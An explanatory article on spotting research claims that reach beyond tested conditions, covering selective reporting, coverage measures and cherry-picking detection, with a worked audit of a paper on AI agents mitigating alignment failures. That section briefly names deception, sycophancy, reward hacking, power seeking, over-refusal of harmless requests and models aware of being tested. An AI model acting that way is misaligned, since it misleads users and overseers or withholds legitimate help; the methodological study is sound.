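# How to detect research claims that reach beyond the conditions tested

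## What it means for a result to rest on untested conditions

A research result rests on untested conditions when the published claim covers cases that nobody tested. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable. A drug trial enrols a few hundred patients to learn about millions, and a machine learning team trains a handful of models to learn about models in general. When the gap is wide and hard to see, readers may mistake a guess about new cases for a finding.

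Suppose a team devises a new way to train language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. The team tests the method on English models with 100 million, 300 million and one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size). All three score better than models trained the ordinary way, and the team publishes a paper whose title says the method "improves language models".

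### Claim scope and tested conditions

The claim scope is the range of cases that a claim covers as worded. Here it is every language model, of any size and in any language. The tested conditions are the settings in which the experiment ran. Here they are three sizes and one language, along with the dataset, the hardware, the time limit and other things the team may not think to list. They also include chance. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one model gave test accuracies from 9% to 99%. An untested condition is a setting inside the claim scope where no experiment ran, such as a Finnish model with ten billion parameters.

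Implied claims also count towards a paper's scope. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist that separates existence proofs from general claims. An existence proof is the claim that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one time. Anything beyond that is a general claim, including a prediction that the behaviour will recur or a statement that a model has some capacity or trait. So "our method improved three English models in March" is an existence proof, while "our method improves language models" is a general claim.

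Condition coverage is the share of the settings within the claim's scope that the team tested. Suppose a reader divides the scope into five model sizes and four languages, and the team tested three of the 20 combinations. Coverage is then 15%. If the reader divides the same scope into forty languages instead, coverage drops to 1.5%, so the figure depends heavily on how finely the reader divides the scope.

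Two kinds of gap are common enough to have names. A gap in scale is a difference in the size of the model, dataset, population or task. For example, a team may test models with up to one billion parameters, while its paper's title covers models many times larger. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used in testing and the cases met in use, as when the test questions are in English and a user types in Finnish. The shift can be less obvious. Gundersen and colleagues cite work in which algorithms did poorly even on new datasets that researchers had rebuilt from the same sources as the old ones.

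Social scientists and medical researchers use the term external validity for the degree to which a result holds for people, places and settings outside the study. Internal validity is a separate matter, which concerns whether the study reached the right answer for the cases it covered. A bigger sample does not necessarily improve external validity. A tip sheet from The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, advises them to check how well a sample represents the larger population before they look at its size. It quotes Corinne Huggins-Manley, a professor of research methodology, who says of even the best American study, "I cannot use statistics to tell you what's going on in China".

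### Three ways to have no Finnish result

The invented paper contains no result for Finnish. The gap has three possible explanations, and each requires different checks.

The team may have trained a Finnish model, seen its scores fall, and left the run out. This would be selective reporting, which means publishing some results or settings and leaving out others in a way that changes what a reader concludes. Readers can't detect it from the paper alone, because a team that never trained a Finnish model could have written the same text. Evidence of the run would be found only in records outside the paper, such as a plan filed beforehand or the automatic log of experiments.

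In *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016) had an unusual chance to compare what researchers measured with what they published, because a competitive grant programme makes its questionnaires and data public. About 40% of the studies did not fully report all experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of the outcome variables on the questionnaire. The published effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if researchers drop disappointing results, but it doesn't show why any particular author dropped a condition, which could be for a reason as ordinary as a badly worded question. The same researchers made a similar comparison for survey experiments in *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* (2015).

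Or perhaps the team never tried Finnish, but the title still describes an improvement to "language models". This is overstatement, wording that is stronger or wider than the evidence in the same document supports. Gundersen and colleagues, who collected 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions in machine learning, call it over-claiming and list it separately from selective reporting. A reader can detect it from the paper alone by comparing the title, which covers all languages, with the methods section, which lists one.

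Overstatement is also easy to correct. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined claims that a model is "state of the art", meaning the best so far, on ten public leaderboards. Readers commonly assume that such a model's lead is large enough to matter, is consistent across tasks, and would remain if a dataset were removed. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one of these assumptions was false. Oh recommends matching the wording to the evidence, which takes no new experiments. The invented team could do this by specifying "English language models of up to one billion parameters" in its title, which would raise its coverage from 15% to 100%.

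In the remaining version, the team never tried Finnish and says so. They write that their experiments cover small English models and that they do not know whether the gains carry over. This is sound reporting because the conditions remain untested, but readers don't have to discover that for themselves. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which concerns research into the inner workings of models, argues that a paper with bounded scope "contributes more than one whose language implies stronger evidence than reported". The author checklist at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, similarly calls for claims that match the results and reflect how far those results should generalize. However, authors fill in the checklist themselves, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which reproduces it, answers this item with "Yes" and one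 line of justification.

An author can give a paper an overly general title and then carefully state the limitation on page nine, so a reader who stops at the abstract will see only the overstatement.

### Publication bias, outcome switching and fabrication

Overstatement is related to several better-known problems. Publication bias occurs when whole studies go unpublished. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* reports that about half of the clinical trials tracked from registration or ethical approval are never published, and that trials with positive outcomes are twice as likely to be published as trials with negative ones. Outcome reporting bias, the medical name for selective reporting, occurs when a published study omits some of the outcomes its authors measured. Outcome switching, in which researchers change a trial's declared main measure after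 the trial starts, is closely related. Overstatement differs from all of these because it can occur even when nothing is missing, as when a team publishes every result but gives the paper too broad a title.

Fabrication is also different, because it means inventing or altering data. In the hypothetical example, every number is real, and another laboratory that trained the same three English models would probably see the same gains. Checks for fabrication would therefore find nothing wrong, whichever of the three histories was true.

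### Why testing is narrow

Conditions go untested mostly for ordinary reasons, of which cost is probably the largest. If training cost is proportional to model size times the amount of text, and the team increases both tenfold, its ten-billion-parameter run costs a hundred times as much as its one-billion-parameter run. The team must also pay for an equally well-tuned model to compare against. Gundersen and colleagues include the computing budget among their 41 choices because a laboratory with money can tune its favoured method so intensively that the comparison loses its meaning.

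Access matters too. Hospitals cannot always release patient data, and an outside team cannot retrain a commercial model whose developer keeps the parameters private. Page limits push the same way, since a table of dull results in a fourth language is an easy thing to cut. (If the results were bad rather than dull, the same cut becomes selective reporting, which is one reason why the motive is so hard to read from the outcome.)

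A result may also not hold for newer models. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference. None looked at a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a model from 2018. Bowman grants that this can be reasonable, because good analysis is slow and an older model lets researchers confirm that they can reproduce known effects. He still calls the BERT-only papers a missed opportunity, because newer models ran with nearly the same code and could behave very differently. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa, a successor, reached 96%.

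Researchers test fewer conditions because they have limited money, access and time. Incentives have more effect on how they word their claims, since a paper about language models will interest more people than one about small English-language models.

Because a gap can have so many innocent explanations, it is poor evidence of bad intent. It is also no evidence that the claim is false. The method in the invented example may work well on a large Finnish model, and another group may already have shown that it does. The gap means that this paper gives no direct support for the claim in that setting. Whether the claim is true there remains open until someone runs the experiment or finds good reason to expect one answer. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers for the distance between the models tested and the best models available at the time, and they wrote,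 "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They decline to name any paper as a bad example, and they offer publication delay and lack of access as possible causes that they did not test.

### Negative claims

Claims of failure can overreach in the same way. If the invented method had produced no gain on three small English models, a claim in the title that it "does not help language models" would have gone just as far beyond the evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical but typical case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on clinical diagnosis, with reasoning switched off and without tools or web search. The abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" (LLMs are large language models), a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads either one draws a reasonable conclusion from what she has read.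 Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their collection frame the conclusion around "AI" as a category rather than the models tested. Their analysis did not confirm that papers with negative conclusions relied on weaker models than papers with positive ones, so broad wording seems to be a general habit rather than one particular to sceptics.

One fair success is enough to show that a model can do a task at all, but to show that it cannot, a researcher would have to rule out every better prompt, tool and computing budget. Evaluators call these kinds of help elicitation. Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) therefore rates positive results on well-designed measures as much more reliable than negative ones, though it allows that some failures, such as those with negation, looked systematic in the models of that time.

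When later researchers test the missing conditions, the broad negative claim can turn out partly right. Bowman's main example is a 2017 experiment that altered the passages in a reading test to fool computers but not people. The best system in that experiment scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on one altered version. Authors kept citing the result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", but by 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69 on the same two versions. The altered passages still lowered the score, but by 20 points instead of 42.

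*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size. Its limitations section describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", a much narrower scope than the title suggests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the failures reflected limits on answer length. One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, takes 2^N − 1 moves for N disks, and the reply estimates that a bare list of moves takes roughly 10(2^N − 1) tokens, the word fragments in which models write, plus a constant. Fifteen disks would need about 330,000 tokens, but eight need only about 2,550, and most models had already collapsed before nine. The reply acknowledges that this is well short of any hard limit and argues instead that the models chose to cut long answers short, which the formula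 cannot establish. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) then split the puzzles into smaller parts and still found failures that answer length did not explain. The original test was flawed, but that did not make the whole claim false. None of the three papers can settle what models released since then can do.

The checks differ mainly in what they require. Some require only the published text. A reader can count how many of the settings in a claim the authors tested, or compare the abstract with the methods, for one paper or a whole literature. Others require plans, logs and code, or a new experiment at a larger scale or under different conditions. Researchers can try the same checks on the model and system cards in which AI developers report their own tests.

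## Measuring how much of a claim was tested

To measure coverage, a reader first has to decide what to count. Take a claim that a filter stops language models from giving dangerous advice. Five factors could plausibly change the result: the language (ten options), the size of the model (three), whether the model has tools such as web search, whether the conversation has one turn or many, and the style of the prompt (three). That makes 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 360 combinations. A study that tested only in English and on one size of model, but included every combination of the other three factors, covered 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of them, or 3.3%.

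Other ways of counting give the same study higher coverage. The five factors have 20 values in total, and the study includes nine (45%). A reader could also count pairs of values, such as Finnish with tools, or a large model with a long conversation. The study covers 31 of the 137 pairs (23%).

### Cells, values and pairs

The figures differ because each measure combines the factors differently. For cells, the shares multiply, so testing one language in ten and one size in three covers only one cell in thirty. For single values, the counts add, so full coverage of the three small factors offsets many of the missing languages. Pairs fall in between. The study covers all 16 pairs among tools, turns and prompt styles, but only 15 of the 121 pairs that involve a language or a size.

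Software testers call these counts combinatorial coverage, or t-way coverage, which is the share of all possible combinations of t factors' values that appear in at least one test. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|, where Uᵗ is the set of valid t-way combinations and Dᵗ is the set of those that occur in the data. Single values correspond to t = 1, pairs to t = 2, and the cells of the invented grid to t = 5.

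Testers usually start with pairs, because most faults in ordinary software need only a few settings to coincide. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that the number of additional faults drops rapidly as t rises above two. Pairs are also cheap to cover. Thirty well-chosen runs, 8.3% of the cells, are enough for all 137. Even the 12 runs of the English study would have gone much further if the authors had spread them over the ten languages and three sizes:

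| What the reader counts | Whole grid | English study | Same number of runs, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 | 9 (45%) | 20 (100%) |
| Pairs of values | 137 | 31 (23%) | up to 85 (62%) |
| Cells | 360 | 12 (3.3%) | 12 (3.3%) |

Spreading the runs across languages, models and tool settings makes a bad score harder to explain. If a team sees one bad score in Finnish on the large model with tools, it can't tell whether the language, the model or the tools caused it.

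"Pairwise coverage" also has more than one definition. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues with four on-off settings, four tests include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of settings for which every combination of values occurs, which gives two out of six, or 33%, for the same tests. The stricter measure isn't always lower, since it would give the English study 30% (three of its ten pairs of factors) instead of 23%.

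Machine learning teams often fix a default configuration and change one factor at a time, which is called base-choice testing in software testing. If every factor has v values, this covers (1 + 2(v − 1)) / v² of the pairs, however many factors there are. That is 75% for two values, 56% for three and 44% for four. Low coverage does not necessarily mean poor testing. Kuhn and colleagues cite a comparison on five programs with 128 planted faults, in which base-choice testing found as many faults as pairwise designs that used more tests.

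Large test suites can cover most pairs without anyone planning it. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that engineers wrote 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft without considering combinatorial coverage, and the tests missed only about 6% of the pairs. The open-source tests for the TLS cipher suite, a set of encryption options for internet connections, covered less than half.

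### Does coverage predict failure?

The evidence for machine learning is mixed. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proposed coverage measures for predicting how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. Cody and colleagues used one of these measures, the share of value combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. They trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, the density of the ink, and the image's position on a map of the data made by a second neural network.

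At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier was right on 49% of the images whose pairs of values had all occurred in training, and on 18% of the images with at least one new pair. Images with a gap in coverage were therefore harder, but accuracy on upright digits was 99%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from images that counted as covered. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were new stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle from 15 to 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

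In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested pairwise designs more directly. They asked four models 1,500 questions about pictures, and distorted the picture (by blurring it, for example), the wording of the question (by adding typing errors, for example), or both. They used five kinds of distortion for pictures and five for wording, each at four strengths, so every question had 40 versions with a single distortion and 400 joint versions with one of each. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly in the original and all 40 single-distortion versions, 26% to 29% failed in at least one joint version. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests failed, so an average score would have looked excellent. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred.

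With only 25 joint tests per question, designs that covered every pair of factor values found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest distortions first found 65% to 68%, and running the tests in an order learned from other models' failures found 80%. These results come from four fairly small open models, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

### What a clean test rules out

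Coverage does not depend on the test results. If every trial succeeded, a reader can calculate how high the true failure rate might still be.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

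Other formulas give slightly different bounds. Wan and Wang had two annotators check 300 of their distorted questions for changes in meaning, and the annotators found none. Wan and Wang report a lower bound of 98.7% on the share of sound questions, which allows for up to 1.3% to be faulty rather than 1%. They used Wilson's formula, whose usual 95% interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

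The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 templates with ten paraphrases each. If the paraphrases of a template always succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 trials' worth of information and the bound is about 10%.

A second restriction matters more here. The bound holds only for the mix of conditions from which the trials came. Let w be the share of real use that falls in a condition nobody tested. In the worst case the system fails there every time, and the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

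(1 − w)(3/n) + w.

With 300 clean trials and a tenth of use in the untested condition, this is 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. More trials of the same kind barely help. With 3,000 the bound is still 10.1%, and no number of them can bring it below 10%. Moving trials helps a great deal. If the testers had taken 30 of the original 300 from the missing condition, in line with its share of use, and all 300 had still succeeded, the overall bound would have been 1%. (For the new condition alone it would be about 10%, since 30 trials can't show more than that.)

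Assuming total failure in the untested condition may be too pessimistic. If the system fails at most k times as often there as in the tested conditions, the bound is (3/n)(1 + w(k − 1)). With the untested condition still at 10% of use, that gives 1.4% for k = 5 and 1.9% for k = 10. The bound also shrinks if usage records show that the untested condition is rarer. At 1% of use, it is about 2% even with total failure.

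The clean test provides no evidence about k, so k has to be estimated from other evidence, such as results from similar systems or an understanding of why failures occur. In the experiment with rotated digits, the error rate was 1% on upright images, 5% at 15 degrees and 56% at 45 degrees, so k was about 5 for a slight tilt and 56 for a strong one. The assumption that large models will behave like small ones also needs its own evidence, because the method with the lower loss (prediction error) in small models can have the higher loss in large ones.

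### Choosing datasets after the results are in

All of this arithmetic assumes that the authors chose their conditions before they saw the results. If they chose them afterwards, a record with no failures may be very weak evidence for the claim.

A new method that is exactly as good as its rival has a 50% chance of winning on any given dataset. If its inventors try it on 20 datasets and publish only four results, they have a 99.9% chance of getting at least four wins to publish. If they had named four datasets in advance, the chance of winning on all of them would have been (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. A reader who sees a table with four wins can't tell the two cases apart. Surveys of whole literatures have found that authors do select datasets, so the first case is plausible.

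Komiyama and Maehara worked out the general theory in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018). They assume the method's advantage on each dataset is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ, measured in units of its standard deviation. If μ is zero, the method is no improvement. A biased author sees the results on all N datasets, publishes a favourable subset, and applies an ordinary significance test as if the subset were random.

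If an author tests a method that offers no improvement on N datasets and publishes only one, the chance of finding one that passes the test at level α is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. With 20 datasets and a 5% level, that is 64%. Komiyama and Maehara prove that requiring results on more datasets makes the problem worse. If the author can leave out somewhat more than half of the datasets, a false claim of improvement becomes almost certain once the number published is large enough.

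This happens because the average advantage needed for significance shrinks with the square root of the number of published datasets, while the average of the best third, for example, stays about the same. With ten published datasets, the threshold is 0.52 standard deviations, and the best ten of 30 worthless results average about 1.1, well above it. The theorem's formal guarantee begins much later, at roughly 860 published datasets when the author publishes a third of those tested.

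Statisticians could correct for the selection by calculating how good the best ten of 30 would look by chance and requiring the published results to beat that. Komiyama and Maehara object that this requires the reader to know how many datasets the author tried, which is rarely possible. They also object that the correction is so strict that it rejects many real but moderate improvements.

The paper favors a check after publication. An inspector draws a fresh random sample of datasets from the same pool, runs the method on them, and compares the average result with the published one. If the published average is higher by more than chance would explain, the inspector concludes that the author selected favorable datasets. The inspector doesn't need to know how many datasets the author tried. The paper also asks authors to claim some minimum improvement rather than any improvement, because the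 inspector can't detect a very small bias from a sample.

To test this, Komiyama and Maehara took 66 public datasets on which one standard method, gradient-boosted trees, beats another, logistic regression, on average. An author who published only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression could claim the opposite with a p-value of about 0.003. An inspector who drew five datasets at random caught the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. That is a high rate for so small a sample, but the test used the most extreme selection possible, and milder selection would be harder to catch. The inspector and the author must also agree on which pool of datasets to draw from. If a method is meant for medical images and the inspector samples images of every kind, the averages could differ even if the author did not select favourable datasets.

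### Scoring a statement by its alternatives

*On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2020) develops a score for detecting cherry-picked comparisons between two points in a dataset. Its example is the claim that summers in the northern hemisphere are colder than winters. In 2012, the temperature in Ann Arbor, Michigan, was 58°F on 18 August and 66°F on 15 March, so two real measurements support the claim. Moving either date by a few days reverses the comparison.

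"On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines" defines the support of a statement as the share of valid alternative comparisons for which it also holds. For the claim that winter is warmer than summer, the statement is that a winter day's temperature minus a summer day's is greater than zero. The calculation uses a range of allowed starting points (all summer days), a range of allowed end points (all winter days), and rules that exclude senseless pairs, such as a summer day in one city and a winter day in another.

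Comparing each of four summer temperatures (58, 75, 80 and 84 degrees) with each of five winter temperatures (28, 31, 35, 41 and 66 degrees) gives 20 pairs. All of these temperatures are invented except the 58 and the 66. The statement holds in only one pair, 58 and 66, so its support is 5%.

The simplest algorithm checks every pair, which takes 100 million comparisons for 10,000 starting points and 10,000 end points. A faster algorithm sorts the end values first. For each starting point, it then uses binary search to find where in the sorted list the condition starts and stops holding, and counts the values in between. This takes about 280,000 steps after the sort and gives the same answer. If rules exclude some of the pairs, the faster algorithm needs a different data structure, but the speedup is similar.

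A later paper by Asudeh, Wu and colleagues, *Perturbation-based Detection and Resolution of Cherry-picking*, extends the definition to any conclusion that depends on a choice. Support is then the fraction of valid choices that lead to the same conclusion. If the invented method won on ten of its 20 datasets and lost on the other ten, 210 of the 4,845 ways to pick four datasets would contain only wins. The statement "our method won on all four datasets" would therefore have a support of 4.3%.

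They also do the reverse and look for the statement with the most support. For the weather data, this means fixing a width of, say, five degrees and finding the five-degree range that contains the most summer-winter differences. Authors could use the same search to find a claim that their data would support.

An average over groups can also hide large subgroups that show the opposite result. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* presents a method that splits the groups in a statement into finer ones, scores how well the statement holds up, and lists the most important counterexamples along with better-supported wordings. Lin, Youngmann and colleagues demonstrate a system that does this in *OREO*. For a claim about ten languages, such a method could show that the average gain came from six of them.

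Calculating any of these scores requires a result for each alternative, or at least for a random sample. A sample of a hundred is enough to estimate support to within about ten percentage points. These results are easy to get from weather records. In machine learning, each missing result may require a new training run, and if the researchers never tested Finnish, the score can't include it. Support is therefore better suited to selective reporting, where the other results exist somewhere, than to conditions that nobody has tested.

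### The choice of factors and weights

The most serious objection to these measures is that someone has to choose the factors and decide how much each value counts. An author who wants a high coverage figure can merge categories or leave out a factor.

Cody and colleagues provide the best evidence for the objection, although they wrote partly to defend coverage. They say their results refute earlier critics' claim that coverage has no correlation with errors on natural inputs. But they also report that the correlation disappeared when they left out one of their four factors, the position on the second network's map, which they had added because the loop and the ink density hardly change when an image is rotated. So coverage correlated with errors once the list included a factor sensitive to the cause of the errors, and the researchers knew the cause because they had rotated the images themselves.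 The refutation is also weaker than it sounds because the critics had measured a different quantity, the coverage of units inside a neural network.

The list also affected Wan and Wang's results. With three kinds of distortion on each side instead of five, they would have found, on average, about three fifths of the vulnerable questions, and the share depended heavily on which three they kept. For language models, *RACC* (2026) proposes measuring how many pairs of safety-related concepts a test suite triggers together. It groups safety scenarios into types using calibration examples, which somebody still has to choose.

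Weights raise the same difficulty. A set of tests that includes every pair is complete only relative to the chosen categories, as *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) points out, and it needn't resemble the data that a system meets in use. In that paper's experiments, the test images became less like the training data as the requirement rose from pairs to combinations of four. Matching tests to real use requires knowing what that use looks like. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) compares test data for an aircraft system with a target distribution, but it relies on expert judgement for the target because operational data were hard to get. The choice of metric is also unsettled. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) covers more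 than ten metrics and still calls choosing among them a critical issue.

The best reply is to accept that the list is a choice and vary it like any other. Asudeh and colleagues do this for rankings. In their example, a company ranks five estate agents by customer satisfaction and sales, with weights of 1.1 and 1.3. By their figures, the full order holds for only about 9% of all possible weightings. But one agent comes first in about 67% of them, so the company can defend its choice of winner far better than its order for the rest. These percentages still depend on which weightings a reader considers reasonable. If sales must count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as satisfaction, the full order holds for 46% of the allowed weightings.

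A reader can treat the English study of the filter in the same way. Because the study varied everything except language and size, its weighted coverage is the share of use that is in English multiplied by the share that involves the tested size, if the two are independent. With shares of 60% and 50%, it covers 30% of use, and with shares of 10% and 20%, it covers 2%. This range is wide, but it makes the disagreement about generality a question about who uses the filter, which usage records could answer. Whatever the weights, the study has no result in nine of the ten languages, although splitting or merging categories can hide this.

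A shared list also makes comparisons fairer. If a reader scores two papers that make the same claim against the same list, neither benefits from convenient categories, particularly if someone other than the authors wrote the list before seeing the results.

Varying the weights on the factors doesn't help with a factor that nobody has thought of. Someone who had described the digits only by shape and ink would have found nearly complete coverage at every angle, and varying the weights would not have revealed that the images had been rotated.

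## Comparing a paper's claims with its own experiments

The easiest check requires only the paper. A reader lists the paper's claims and the conditions tested, then compares the two. This can reveal overstatement but not selective reporting, which takes an experiment plan or a run log to detect.

The steps are:

1. Copy each claim word for word from the title, abstract, introduction, figure captions and conclusion. Split any sentence that makes more than one claim.
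2. List the conditions that the wording implies. An unqualified plural such as "language models" covers every size, language and developer.
3. List the conditions that the authors tested, which usually means reading the methods, the tables and the appendices.
4. Mark every condition that the claim covers and the authors did not test.
5. Look for an admission of the gap, and note how far it is from the claim.
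6. Judge whether the gap could change the result. This takes a specific reason, because otherwise every missing condition would count as a fault.

Most of this is clerical. Judging whether a gap matters takes knowledge of the field, and experts often disagree about it.

### A worked example

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a test of whether AI agents can do one kind of safety research. In the main experiments, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. They tried to reduce an "alignment failure", an unwanted behaviour such as deception or sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), in a smaller model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and tried again,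 for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations of up to five turns, and on larger models.

| Claim | What the wording covers | What the authors tested | Do they admit the gap? | Could it change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents can mitigate well-characterized failures | Every failure with good public benchmarks | Ten failures | Yes | Possibly, since results varied widely among the ten |
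| The methods largely preserve general capability | Coding, other languages, everyday helpfulness and much else | College-level knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following | Yes | Yes, if a method teaches a model to refuse harmless requests |
| The methods work on models up to 4.7 times larger | Some larger models | One larger model per failure, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size | "Up to" is part of the claim | Possibly, at much larger sizes |
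| The best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers | Researchers working as they normally would | 30 ideas from 28 people, on seven of the ten failures, with no chance to revise | Yes | Yes, because the agents could revise |
| The failures stay mitigated | Models that go on to further training | Models with no extensive training afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| "Automated researchers" can do all this | Agents built on any capable model | Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments | Not in the limitations section | Yes, if a weaker model finds worse methods |

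The capability claim goes furthest beyond the experiments. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of three tests fell entirely below the original model's interval. That rule allows fairly large losses. If a test had 500 questions and the original model answered 60% correctly, the trained model could score eight percentage points lower and still pass. With 1,000 questions, it could score six points lower.

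The paper also contains evidence that the missing conditions matter. In later experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues filtered out methods that made a model refuse harmless requests or made it more aware that it was being tested. They also had the agents work on all ten failures together, because fixing one can worsen another. The ten main experiments had only the capability check. A method that taught a small model to refuse anything unusual might therefore score well against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) without making the model worse at mathematics.

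The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It says that its methods "may harm unmeasured capabilities", that benchmarks are only a proxy for behaviour in deployment, and that stronger researchers with more time might have had better ideas. It also says that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The only gap in the table that it doesn't mention is its dependence on one AI model. This gap is modest, because a title with "can" needs little more than one example to support it.

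The claim about larger models is accurate but easy to misread, because the factor of 4.7 applies to only one failure, power seeking. For half of the ten failures, the larger model was only twice the size, and none of these larger models had more than 14 billion parameters. In separate runs, the agents developed methods directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Those runs show that agents can find a method at that size, but they don't test whether a method found on a small model carries over to a larger one.

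The paper also exists in two versions with different wording. A copy on Anthropic's website is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). Its abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", where the other copy has "largely preserving", and omits "one-shot" from the description of the human researchers' ideas. The headline numbers are the same. A blog version by Chen and colleagues uses both wordings, with "reliably" in the title, "largely preserving" in the summary and "preserving" in the results. Anthropic's public summary makes the strongest claim, that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". It isn't clear which wording came first, so the differences aren't evidence of a correction.

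The word "reliably" in the title suggests consistent success. Chen and colleagues report that the best method closed 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but only 26% for sycophancy. It closed less than half the gap for four of the ten failures. The agents improved the score for every failure, so "reliably" is defensible in that sense, but a reader could easily take it to mean more.

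### Asking authors to state the limits

The comparison is easier when authors state the limits of their claims themselves. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every empirical paper in psychology include a statement of the populations to which its authors expect the findings to apply, with reasons. The statement covers the participants, materials, procedure, and time and place. If the authors have no reason to believe the result depends on anything else, they end by saying so.

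With that last sentence, the paper predicts that the effect does not depend on anything the statement leaves out. If another laboratory changes something the statement does not mention and the effect disappears, the original claim was too broad. If the effect disappears outside the stated limits, the claim still stands. An ordinary limitations section can rarely be tested this way, because it lists what the authors did not do without saying what they expect would have happened.

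For the automated researchers, a statement might specify failures that several public benchmarks measure, open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and agents at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.8. It could add that the paper presents no evidence about coding, other languages or models that undergo further training. Someone who has read the whole paper would already know all this, but the statement would replace most of the table above.

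Two machine learning checklists ask for similar information. The NeurIPS checklist has an item on matching claims to results and another on limitations. The limitations item asks authors to reflect on the scope of their claims, for instance if they used only a few datasets or did only a few runs, and says that reviewers will not penalize honesty. REFORMS, a 32-item checklist by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2024), is for scientists in any field who use machine learning. It asks authors to define the scope of a claim by naming the population or distribution it is about. Later it asks for evidence of external validity and for the contexts in which they do not expect the findings to hold.

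Somebody still has to compare the answers with the experiments by hand. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives this work as one reason to automate the comparison.

### Scoring overstatement with language models

RIGOURATE scores one sentence at a time. James and colleagues collected 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Eight language models voted on which sentences in each abstract and introduction stated the authors' own claims. The reported total is 10,641 claims, although the paper's training, development and test sets add to 10,568. The models then picked out the text, tables and figures that supported each claim and scored the claim from 0 (the evidence fully supports the wording) to 1 (clearly overstated). Each model did this first with the paper alone and then again with each peer review.

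The score is therefore a language model's opinion, sometimes formed after reading a reviewer's. Reviews changed the scores only a little, raising them by 0.028 on average, and the scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79. Reviewers also affected which papers were included, because James and colleagues kept only those to which every reviewer had given the same overall score. This excluded papers that reviewers disagreed about, which may well include the ones whose claims are hardest to judge.

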